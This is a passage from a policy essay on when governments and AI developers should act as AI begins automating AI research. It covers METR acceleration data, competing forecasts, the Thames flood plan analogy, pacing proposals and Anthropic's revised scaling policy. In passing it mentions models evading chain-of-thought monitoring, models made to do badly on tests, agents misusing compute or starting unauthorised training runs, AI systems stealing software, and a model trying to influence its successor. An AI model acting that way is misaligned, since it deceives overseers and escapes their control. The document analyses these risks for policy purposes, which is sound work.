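The timing rule assumes that *T* stays constant, but *T* will change if AI systems speed up AI research. The best evidence so far suggests that they are already doing so at Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that its models were improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR roughly estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

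If growth in time horizons sped up by the same amount, a four-month doubling time would become two months. A year would then contain six doublings, and the trigger for the 160-hour milestone would fall from 20 hours to 2.5 hours.

There are good reasons for caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. The comparison also uses tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. IFP noted that, as of August, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration.

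Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the two findings can be reconciled because the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, which Epoch AI could not test. If he is right, a government that calculates *T* from public models will set its trigger too late, so it needs developers to report on their internal models.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an earlier LessWrong post about METR's January figures, had instead predicted that growth would slow, probably in 2026 or 2027. It argued that the rapid growth since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used little of their computing power, but the post argued that they could not keep up that pace once it used a sizeable share. METR's finding at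 Anthropic counts against a slowdown in 2026, at least at that company, but one could still come in 2027.

### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasts for AI research often describe different milestones, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. The table compares some forecasts current in 2026. The company estimates and METR's simple model come from IFP, and the AI Futures Project's forecast date was quoted by the reader who disputed the project's legal claim. The last row shows the slower of two clusters of opinion at a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

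| Forecaster | What is supposed to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic | AI does all AI research and development | By 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can do all the coding at a leading AI company | June 2028 |
| *METR time horizons now 10x year* | Artificial general intelligence | Median of about three years from early 2026 |
| METR's simple model | AI does more than 99% of AI research and development tasks | By 2032 |
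| Slower cluster at Georgetown | AI matches people in every key area | No date, because progress levels off first |

AI could take over all the coding in 2028, and people might still have to choose research directions in 2032. The forecasts conflict directly only on whether the last few tasks will delay overall progress. A milestone that specifies the tasks removes some of the disagreement, and IFP hopes concrete thresholds will help the different camps compromise.

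In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to the measure itself, citing data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is a serious problem for a trigger based on tidy test tasks, because officials may act too soon if the danger comes from real research. But a company's data reflect its current tools and habits as well as its models, and those tools and habits can improve quickly.

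The Georgetown workshop brought together people from frontier companies, government, universities and civil society in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes why the two groups kept failing to address each other's arguments. One group expected each automated task to speed up the automation of the next, until AI far exceeded human ability. The other expected progress to level off, perhaps because AI takes over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check. Faster coding would then bring researchers sooner to the work that AI cannot do.

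According to the workshop, new evidence might not settle the disagreement, because each side can explain away results that don't fit its view. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, the slow camp sees a limit on the model's general intelligence, while the fast camp blames poor software that somebody will soon fix. When AI automates more research tasks, the slow camp can reply that the remaining tasks are different in kind. Toner and colleagues concluded that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

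Events in November 2026 partly tested that conclusion. Zvi reports that METR's findings at Anthropic persuaded many people to expect faster progress, so evidence can change minds. That same month, Naam still used other company data to argue for the slow view. Even so, the participants agreed that an extreme acceleration was possible and that this possibility justified preparing immediately.

### The Thames flood plan

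London's flood planners had to set a decision date under similar disagreement. The Thames Barrier has protected the city since 1982, but rising seas will eventually make it inadequate. In its 2012 Thames Estuary 2100 plan, the Environment Agency expected roughly 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 but also considered a worst case of 2.7 metres. Building a barrier for the worst case might have wasted a huge amount of money, but it would have been disastrous to build one too late.

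The plan therefore lists several options for the barrier, including building a new one downstream, and postpones the choice. In the meantime, the agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, storm surge height, peak river flows, the condition of the flood defences, how often the barrier closes and how much people are building on the flood plain. It reviews the results every five years and the whole plan every ten.

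The lead time determines the decision date. Under the 2023 update, the agency and its partners must choose an option by 2040 so that it can be working by 2070, which leaves 30 years for design, funding, planning permission and construction. The walls upriver of the barrier now need raising by 2050, fifteen years earlier than in the original plan.

A simplified example shows how new estimates change the deadline for a decision. Suppose London needs a new barrier once the sea has risen another 60 centimetres, and that the work takes 30 years. If the sea rises 6 millimetres a year, it will reach that level in 100 years, so the city can wait 70 years to decide, by which time the sea will have risen 42 centimetres. If a review finds that the sea is rising 10 millimetres a year, it will reach that level in 60 years, so the city must decide within 30 years, before the rise exceeds 30 centimetres.

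AI policy could copy the Thames plan's practice of recalculating the trigger at fixed intervals, but the intervals would need to be much shorter than five years. Over five years, the sea rises 5 centimetres in the faster case, while a time horizon that doubled every four months would grow about 33,000-fold. The interval between Thames reviews is about a sixth of the plan's lead time, and the same proportion for an AI safeguard with a 12-month lead time would mean a review every two months. That schedule would be hard to keep when a single laboratory trial takes eight weeks, so the agency would need quick tests and the power to change a trigger without a new law.

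The Thames tide is also much easier to measure than AI progress. Tide gauges measure the same water every year, whereas AI tests stop being useful over time and their replacements show different trends. Better AI can speed up AI research, but a higher sea level doesn't make the sea rise faster. No company makes money from a higher tide, so nobody in London has a commercial reason to dispute the reading, as AI developers might.

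### A jump with no usable warning

Critics of AI triggers can fairly say that AI sometimes advances too suddenly for a trigger to give warning, just as a flood plan would fail if the sea could rise a metre overnight. If progress follows a smooth trend, a trigger at 20 hours gives a year's notice of a milestone at 160 hours. But if one new model goes from 15 hours to 200, it reaches the trigger and the milestone on the same day, leaving no time to prepare.

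One measure may have come close to this in 2026. Researchers estimated how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning. This matters because developers read the written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Using data up to April 2026, they forecast that models would manage tasks of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported a result for Astra in line with AISI's estimate of 30 minutes, which covered only mathematics. The tests included few long tasks, so the exact figure is uncertain, but progress came years sooner than forecast.

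A larger buffer can absorb a jump of a known size. To allow for a fourfold jump on top of three ordinary doublings, officials would divide the milestone by 4 × 8 = 32 and act at 5 hours instead of 20. But nobody knows how large the next jump will be, and each increase in the buffer produces more false alarms.

A better response is to watch precursors, because a jump in the final result may follow steadier progress in its parts. For AI research, Toner and colleagues describe a ladder of four rungs: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction of research. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next. But they acknowledge that there may be little data on the top rungs until shortly before full automation.

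*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests of public models, which include tasks that need judgment. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The first useful design would be a reasonable warning that AI had started on the third rung, but it might come only months before the fourth.

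Preparing the policy step beforehand is more dependable, because it doesn't require anyone to guess which precursor matters. Suppose a government passes the law, hires the staff and has the safeguard built and tested, so that putting it into effect takes one month instead of twelve. The triggers for the 160-hour milestone then change as follows:

| Doubling time | Trigger with 12 months' lead time | Trigger with 1 month's lead time |
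|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 47 hours | 145 hours |
| 4 months | 20 hours | 135 hours |
| 89 days | 9 hours | 126 hours |

With a year's lead time, the highest trigger is five times the lowest, so disagreement about *T* matters a great deal. With a month's lead time, the difference is about 15%. A government that can't settle the forecasting dispute can therefore make it much less important by shortening its lead time. It could also keep the trigger at 20 hours and use the time gained to protect against a sudden jump in capability. At a four-month doubling time, a new model could then jump to almost seven times the trigger and the safeguard would still be ready in time. Toner and colleagues similarly call for "break-glass plans", emergency plans for a rapid rise in capability.

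Even one month is too long if the model that passes the milestone is already in use inside the company. The remaining option is to act without a trigger. AISI cannot say when AI will reach any particular threshold, and it tells organisations to strengthen their basic computer security now. Even the sceptical official in the earlier example has little reason to object to software updates and access controls, which also keep out human hackers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relays an argument from people who question how urgent the danger is: GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. There may therefore be some time between a sudden jump in test scores and serious harm, but a government would be unwise to count on it.

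## Which policy steps to attach

A policy step can be as mild as a confidential report to a government or as drastic as a ban on training better models. A ban needs much more evidence than a report, because a mistaken ban could make a country lose its lead in AI, while a mistaken report wastes a few days of staff time.

### From disclosure to a halt

The table lists six steps, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

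| Step | What a false alarm costs | How far a government can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Staff time, and perhaps a commercial secret | It can end the reporting, but a published secret stays public |
| Closer testing | Testers' pay and a few weeks of delay | Almost completely |
| Stronger security | Construction costs and slower research | It can relax the rules, but the company has already spent the money |
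| Limited release | Lost sales, and customers who go without a useful model | Within weeks |
| Redirected resources | Slower progress on new models | Companies can move chips back quickly, but staff more slowly |
| Halt | Most of the value of new models, and possibly the lead over rivals | It can lift the ban, but may not recover the lead |

Under the cost-loss rule, a step that imposes little burden is worthwhile even when the danger is improbable, so it can have an early trigger. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, has such a trigger. As IFP describes it, a developer would have to file a report if an internal model had shown, unprompted, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Lawyers could dispute the meaning of "materially" for months, and some models may already qualify. These problems hardly matter for a report, because an unnecessary one does little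 harm, but they would make the same wording intolerable as the trigger for a halt.

Limited release has already been tried. In 2026, export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after officials decided that the model had similar capabilities. Anthropic's customers got their access back, so the step was disruptive but reversible.

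A reversible step needs less evidence if a good test can quickly show whether the danger is real. Suppose a halt costs $1 billion a week and would prevent a catastrophe costing $200 billion. If testers can find out within three weeks, a false alarm costs $3 billion, and the halt is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above 1.5%. If they need a year, a false alarm costs $52 billion and the threshold rises to 26%. Better tests make every later step cheaper, which is a good reason to fund testing early.

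Security is an exception to the rule that expensive steps should come late, because stolen model weights can't be recovered and good security takes years to build. RAND estimates, as quoted by IFP, that a data center able to protect weights from the most capable attackers would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million at full scale. With a lead time of two years and a time horizon that doubles every four months, the trigger for having security ready by the 160-hour milestone used earlier would be a time horizon of 2.5 hours, which leading models passed some time ago.

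### What the employees' letter left open

Automated AI research has attracted more competing proposals than any other milestone. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a letter from employees of frontier companies, brought the subject to wide attention. By September it had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The letter argues that AI companies could be close to automating their research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control. Society may need "the option to buy time", but no company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

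The letter asks for preparation. It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and Zvi reads it the same way in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. It also doesn't define pacing, so a government that wanted to act on it would still have to decide which research to slow, by how much, for how long, at what milestone and on whose order.

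The signatories' comments differ on what should be done. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants the world to coordinate to slow down. Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind wants tools for pacing "the riskiest capabilities", which could leave most research unrestricted. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, commenting on a later version of the letter, says that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad implementation could make things worse. The letter's loose wording probably helped people with such different views sign it, but it left others to make the hard choices.

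### Two deadlines from a workshop

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* was an earlier, more specific proposal. It came out of a two-day workshop in which 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government agreed on two thresholds and four recommendations. Its authors work at Western and Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua and Fudan universities, which is some evidence that experts in rival countries can agree on basic precautions.

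A company crosses the threshold for automating most of its research when giving up AI agents would cost it more productivity than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. If a company with 1,000 such staff would rather lose 500 of them than its AI agents, it has reached this point. By then, the paper recommends, it should:

- thoroughly understand how it trains its models, tests them and establishes that they are safe, even where AI agents do much of the work
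- be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting a training run without permission

The other threshold concerns speed. AI agents cross it if they can rapidly improve AI systems, perhaps within a year, until those systems could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They must be able to do this with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and with less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training. The workshop's participants thought AI might never cross this threshold. They recommend that before it does, developers should:

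- rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research
- have security strong enough to stop outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software

None of these steps would directly slow AI research. They are also not policy steps in the usual sense, because the paper describes its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". Each threshold serves as a deadline. A developer estimates when it will reach the threshold, then counts back to work out when to start preparing. According to the paper, most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that expects to automate most of its research in 2028 should have started by 2026.

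Telling a government about a catastrophic risk is probably the least burdensome of the four recommendations, but oddly it has the later deadline. The paper's reason is that governments may fall behind once capabilities improve very quickly. But governments would be better prepared if the reports had started earlier, and a mistaken report would do little harm. The paper also offers no metric for the speed threshold, and speed is harder to measure than automation itself, so a company could not easily tell when it had reached the deadline.

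### A plan that leaves the decision open

IFP proposes that the government write its plan now and decide later whether to use it. The work would fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that evaluates AI models. CAISI would take public input from companies and outside experts, then write guidelines that specify:

- thresholds of unacceptable risk from automated AI research
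- if-then commitments for safeguards and release decisions
- how much human oversight automated research needs
- how companies should divide resources between making models more capable and keeping them under control

A company's breach of a risk threshold would "trigger consideration" of moving its researchers and chips from automated research to safety, the spread of existing AI or protection against misuse. The guidelines would explain how to do this without ruining the companies.

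IFP's example thresholds, which it offers as illustrations rather than proposals, show how much work remains. One is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, such as RSA, which protects much of the world's online communication. Officials could recognize this fairly easily, but it would be alarmingly late to start planning a response. Another is a set amount of improvement in models over a given period, which would give earlier warning but is harder to connect to a particular harm.

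IFP does not think the present level of automation justifies carrying out such a plan, and it does not ask the government or companies to commit to one. It sees most of the value in the planning itself, because officials and companies would have worked out what to do on the "day after" explosive growth in capabilities. This is useful, but a plan that nobody has promised to follow gives much weaker protection than an if-then commitment.

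For the steps to take immediately, IFP sets five criteria. A measure should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage
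5. avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies

A ban on new data centers, which some politicians have proposed, would be a very poor step to attach. It would deprive hospitals and small businesses, as well as AI researchers, of computing power, and the country would lose a great deal if the risks turned out to be small. A national system for detecting new pathogens, for which IFP suggests $80 million a year, would be a much better choice. It would give warning of natural viruses as well as engineered ones, so the money would be well spent even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon.

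Measures of this kind can also postpone the need for harsher ones, because better defenses let models become more capable before anyone has to restrict them. IFP argues that the US government would not have needed to restrict Claude Mythos if the country's software had been secure and its defenders had been able to fix new vulnerabilities quickly.

Some of IFP's 23 recommendations fit the criteria less well. IFP estimates that America leads China by about eight months, and it wants to extend that lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It thinks policy could, in the best case, extend the lead to more than two years, which would give American companies time to be more careful. When Fist and Khan, two of the people behind the report, summarized it for the blog Noahpinion, a reader objected that extending the lead presumably means continuing to accelerate research inside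 the companies. Chip controls partly answer this objection, because they extend the lead by slowing China. But a longer lead improves safety only if companies use it to slow down, and IFP's plan doesn't require them to.

The government has taken a small step in this direction. In October 2026, three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents where an AI agent exceeds its instructions, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. CAISI, which now seems to be called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, helped write them. The practices are voluntary and include a risk assessment before each training run. They prepare companies for accidents but don't address when research has become too fast.

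### Four ways to slow research

The AI Futures Project is much more willing to restrict research directly. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published days after the employees' letter, sets out four options and describes them as less polished than the group's earlier work.

| Option | Illustrative number | What the group doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | 100% of compute serves outside customers | Companies could stockpile training data, and people could still make existing models more efficient |
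| Minimum compute shares | 70% for outside customers, 25% for published safety work | Most of the extra time comes too early, and publication may make safety work less useful |
| Age limit on research models | At least 9 months since training ended | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Ceiling on risk | 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Assessors may be wrong, biased or under pressure |

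The group suggests starting with the pause because it is simple, then moving to a more sustainable policy. It would choose either the compute shares or the age limit, and introduce the risk ceiling once the necessary institutions existed. If dangerous capabilities seemed far enough away, it might skip the pause.

**Compute shares.** Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 to develop new models and 40,000 to serve customers. Under the proposed shares, 70,000 would serve customers and 25,000 would do safety research, leaving 5,000 to make models more capable, a twelfth of the original 60,000. The real reduction would be smaller, because safety research often produces ideas that also make models more capable. The group models this effect as equivalent to another 5% of compute, which would bring the total to 10,000 chips, a sixth of the original 60,000.

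The company would have a reason to label ordinary research as safety research, and a regulator would struggle to tell the difference. The group would make the company publish the results and most of the code, so a company that mislabeled its research would pay for all of it and share the benefit with every competitor. However, to avoid revealing its best methods, a company might do its safety research on outdated ones. The group would therefore start with a 5% share, adjust the publication rules, and raise the share once the rules worked.

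A company could also get around the customer share by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models, then buying the data. Auditors would need to enforce a ban on buying such data and on training with customers' data. The group wants officials to adjust the shares based on how fast models improve, which would also give companies a reason to make their models do badly on tests. It thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to see what it can really do.

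**An age limit** would let a company sell its newest model but require it to use one from nine months earlier for research. If time horizons double every four months, the newest model can handle tasks almost five times as long as the older one can. The limit would reverse the usual order, in which a company uses a model internally before selling it, and give the public and outside researchers time to find problems.

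Another advantage of the age limit is that its effect grows with the danger. If AI hardly speeds up research, an old model is nearly as good as a new one, so the rule has little effect. If progress is extremely fast, a nine-month-old model is far behind and the rule slows research a great deal. People who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development therefore have little reason to object. But the group had examined the age limit in less depth than its other options. Exceptions for testing and safety research would be sensible, but companies could exploit them.

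**A ceiling on risk.** Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance of each company's operations causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would require the company to keep that chance below a set limit. Unlike the other options, this would reward a company for making its systems safer as well as for slowing down. For example, a company might choose a less efficient kind of model whose reasoning people could read, or withdraw a model it had caught trying to influence its successor.

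The illustrative limit of 1% a month is extremely loose. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 17 months, the chance that all of them avoid catastrophe is 0.99⁵¹, or about 60%. The remaining 40% chance of disaster is the level the group thought America might achieve in its example while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed. The group calls the limit "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about 14,000 times that rate.

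The ceiling also has the same weakness as any milestone based on estimated risk, because no assessor has the evidence to tell a monthly risk of 1% from one of 3%. The group acknowledges that companies would pressure assessors, and that a government could use a subjective rating to punish a company it disliked.

### Comparing the two plans

| | IFP | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| What happens at the milestone | Officials consider moving resources | The government restricts compute, research models or risk |
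| Cost before the milestone | Mainly public money for preparation | Pilot schemes, such as a 5% to 20% share for safety research |
| Cost afterwards | Depends on what officials decide | Very high for the pause and the full compute shares |
| Main way to evade or misuse it | Officials delay, or companies disguise their training | Companies relabel research, or a government abuses risk ratings |
| Assumption about China | America can extend its lead, and verification can make agreements possible | America has enough of a lead to slow down alone for a while |

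Neither plan is fully automatic. IFP's plan leaves officials with a decision to make after the threshold is crossed, when they will be under great pressure from companies and may have little time. The AI Futures Project specifies the restrictions companies would face but not a test that would trigger them. It is confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to begin sooner. They also worry that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached this point, it may have passed more dangerous ones.

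IFP is right that a mistaken slowdown could delay medical treatments and economic growth. Its plan is easier to defend if automated research turns out to be harmless, while the case for the AI Futures Project's restrictions is stronger if progress is about to accelerate sharply, because a government that waits until then to consider its options may be too late. A reasonable compromise would be to adopt IFP's preparations and test the restrictions on a small scale. Every member of the AI Futures Project supports an immediate pilot, and setting aside a 5% share for published safety research would show whether auditors can enforce the rule before anything important depends on it.

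The compute shares are clearly harder to misuse than a risk ceiling, because they apply equally to every frontier company and an auditor can check how many chips serve customers. A company might bribe an official to ignore a violation, but the violation would be easier to prove than bias in a risk rating. IFP's wording gives officials the most discretion, so they could be lenient with a favored company without breaking any rule.

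The plans are most vulnerable to China catching up. The AI Futures Project estimates America's lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if America halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. A year is therefore roughly the most time America could gain by slowing down on its own. If Chinese companies depend less on American work than the group assumes, that time could be half as long.

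A longer slowdown would need an agreement, and each side would have to check that the other was keeping it. IFP describes several methods, such as measuring a data center's power use to tell whether it is training models or serving customers. None is ready, and a company might disguise one kind of work as the other. IFP counts barely 50 people in the world working on the technical side of the problem. Without better methods, it warns, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing", because governments would have to inspect data centers on a huge scale or shut them down. China's attitude is another obstacle. By September, China was calling pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

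The less burdensome steps also have better political prospects in the United States. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects large majorities in both parties to support protecting model weights from theft, and sees signs of similar support for mandatory incident reports. President Trump strongly opposes pacing and could veto it.

### The waiting period

At the end of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a step similar to the age limit. It suggests legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

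Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, responded for the AI Futures Project the next day. He welcomes the waiting period but thinks it should be longer. The group's model gives the following median delays, all of them very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
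| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the group's model, by comparison, postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A waiting period of several weeks has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and so keeps slowing the process down. Policymakers should therefore judge a step by how much it delays dangerous capabilities, not by how long a company has to wait.

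The two sides disagree much more about a halt. Amodei calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, far longer than America's lead. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that careful management and moderate caution will be enough. A wait of a few months at each new model may be adequate if Amodei is right about the difficulty, but much more would be needed if Lifland is right.

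The AI Futures Project had also changed its mind about its four options. In August it thought a well-run risk ceiling was the best of them. By December it thought that using safety assessments to set the pace was the wrong approach for now, and it preferred caps on the compute companies use for research. That preference makes sense while nobody can estimate the risk reliably, because auditors can already count chips.

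Amodei's waiting period has a loophole that legislators would need to close. It would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a series of small improvements and claim that none was significant. After eight successive improvements of 10%, a model would be more than twice as good as the original. Lifland assumes in his estimates that the wait applies to every improvement, however small, and he calls this assumption generous. A safer rule would compare each new model with the best one that had already completed its wait, so that small improvements would count together.

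## Whether the step is taken when the milestone arrives

A company loses very little by promising to pause at a milestone that is years away. Once the milestone arrives, keeping the promise may cost billions of dollars, and rivals that promised nothing can use the delay to get ahead. The company can then have good reasons to break a promise that it had good reasons to make, which is known as the commitment problem.

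### Two companies and a pause

Suppose two companies each have a model that has just reached a dangerous milestone. Each can pause for six months to build safeguards, or carry on. If both carry on, each earns $10 billion over the next year. If both pause, each earns $9 billion. If only one pauses, it earns $4 billion, while its rival takes its customers and earns $14 billion.

Each company that carries on also adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost both companies $100 billion. The table shows their earnings minus this expected loss, in billions of dollars.

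| | Beta pauses | Beta carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha pauses | Alpha 9, Beta 9 | Alpha 3, Beta 13 |
| Alpha carries on | Alpha 13, Beta 3 | Alpha 8, Beta 8 |

Alpha and Beta are each better off carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and get 8 each, though both would prefer the 9 they could have had by pausing together. The table also leaves out everyone else, who would bear most of the damage from a catastrophe.

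Suppose Alpha had promised three years earlier to pause at this milestone, whatever Beta did. It saw only a 10% chance of ever having to pause. Pausing alone costs it $5 billion (8 minus 3), so the expected cost of the promise was $0.5 billion. In return, the promise helped Alpha recruit careful researchers and reassure regulators, which was worth $1 billion, so making it was a good decision.

When the milestone arrives, Alpha has already gained that $1 billion. Keeping the promise now costs the full $5 billion, while breaking it would only damage Alpha's reputation. If that damage amounts to $2 billion, a company that cares only about money will break its promise. To prevent this, somebody has to make breaking the promise cost more than $5 billion, or make sure that Alpha doesn't pause alone.

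### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. In a later version, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

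The pledge always had an exception, which grew over time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new policies for the research organization GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover ordinary competition, so that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act.

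Anthropic never had to choose between pausing and using this exception. In May 2025 it applied the stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 at a reasonable cost. The next levels looked much harder to meet. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it added that ruling out that a model had reached this threshold was becoming difficult, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published a new policy without that threshold.

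### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced the pledge with two lists of measures for each capability threshold. The first list contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the second contains what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic will argue for the measures on the second list and try to set an example, but it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

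The lists differ most for automated AI research. Under the industry list, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including the most capable states and the company's own chief executive, could use or steal its model to cause a catastrophe, and show that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. A company could complete everything on Anthropic's own list on schedule and still have a dangerous model. That list consists of ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, systematic tests of Claude's behavior, better internal attempts to defeat its safeguards, and a published report with outside review.

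Anthropic still makes some firm commitments. It will keep its protections against helping novices make chemical or biological weapons at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, the report must compare their safeguards with its own and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the report.

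Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. It also makes a weaker promise about individual safeguards.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
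| It has strong evidence that every competitor at this level has strong safeguards | Delay as needed until its own are at least as good |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

If a careless rival is level with Anthropic, neither duty to delay applies. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them only if competitors fell short, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if competitors do well or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, which it expects to be common. A lack of evidence would have favored a pause under the old policy but now favors carrying on.

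Anthropic has since made several smaller changes. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, though this does not oblige it to pause. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, keeps the two lists and defines the threshold for automated AI research more precisely. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also do so if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

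That autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which came close to this condition. The estimate was uncertain enough for Anthropic to dispute whether it met the definition, but the dispute now matters less. If Anthropic decides it has passed the threshold, it must carry out its own list of measures, but it has to delay only if one of the two situations in the table applies.

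### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic's main reason for the change is the situation Alpha faces when Beta carries on. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.

Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons in its announcement of the new version. Biology tests could no longer show that the risk from its models was low, but they were too weak to persuade other companies and governments that it was high. Governments had also acted slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Finally, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels, since RAND calls its strictest security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely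 enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

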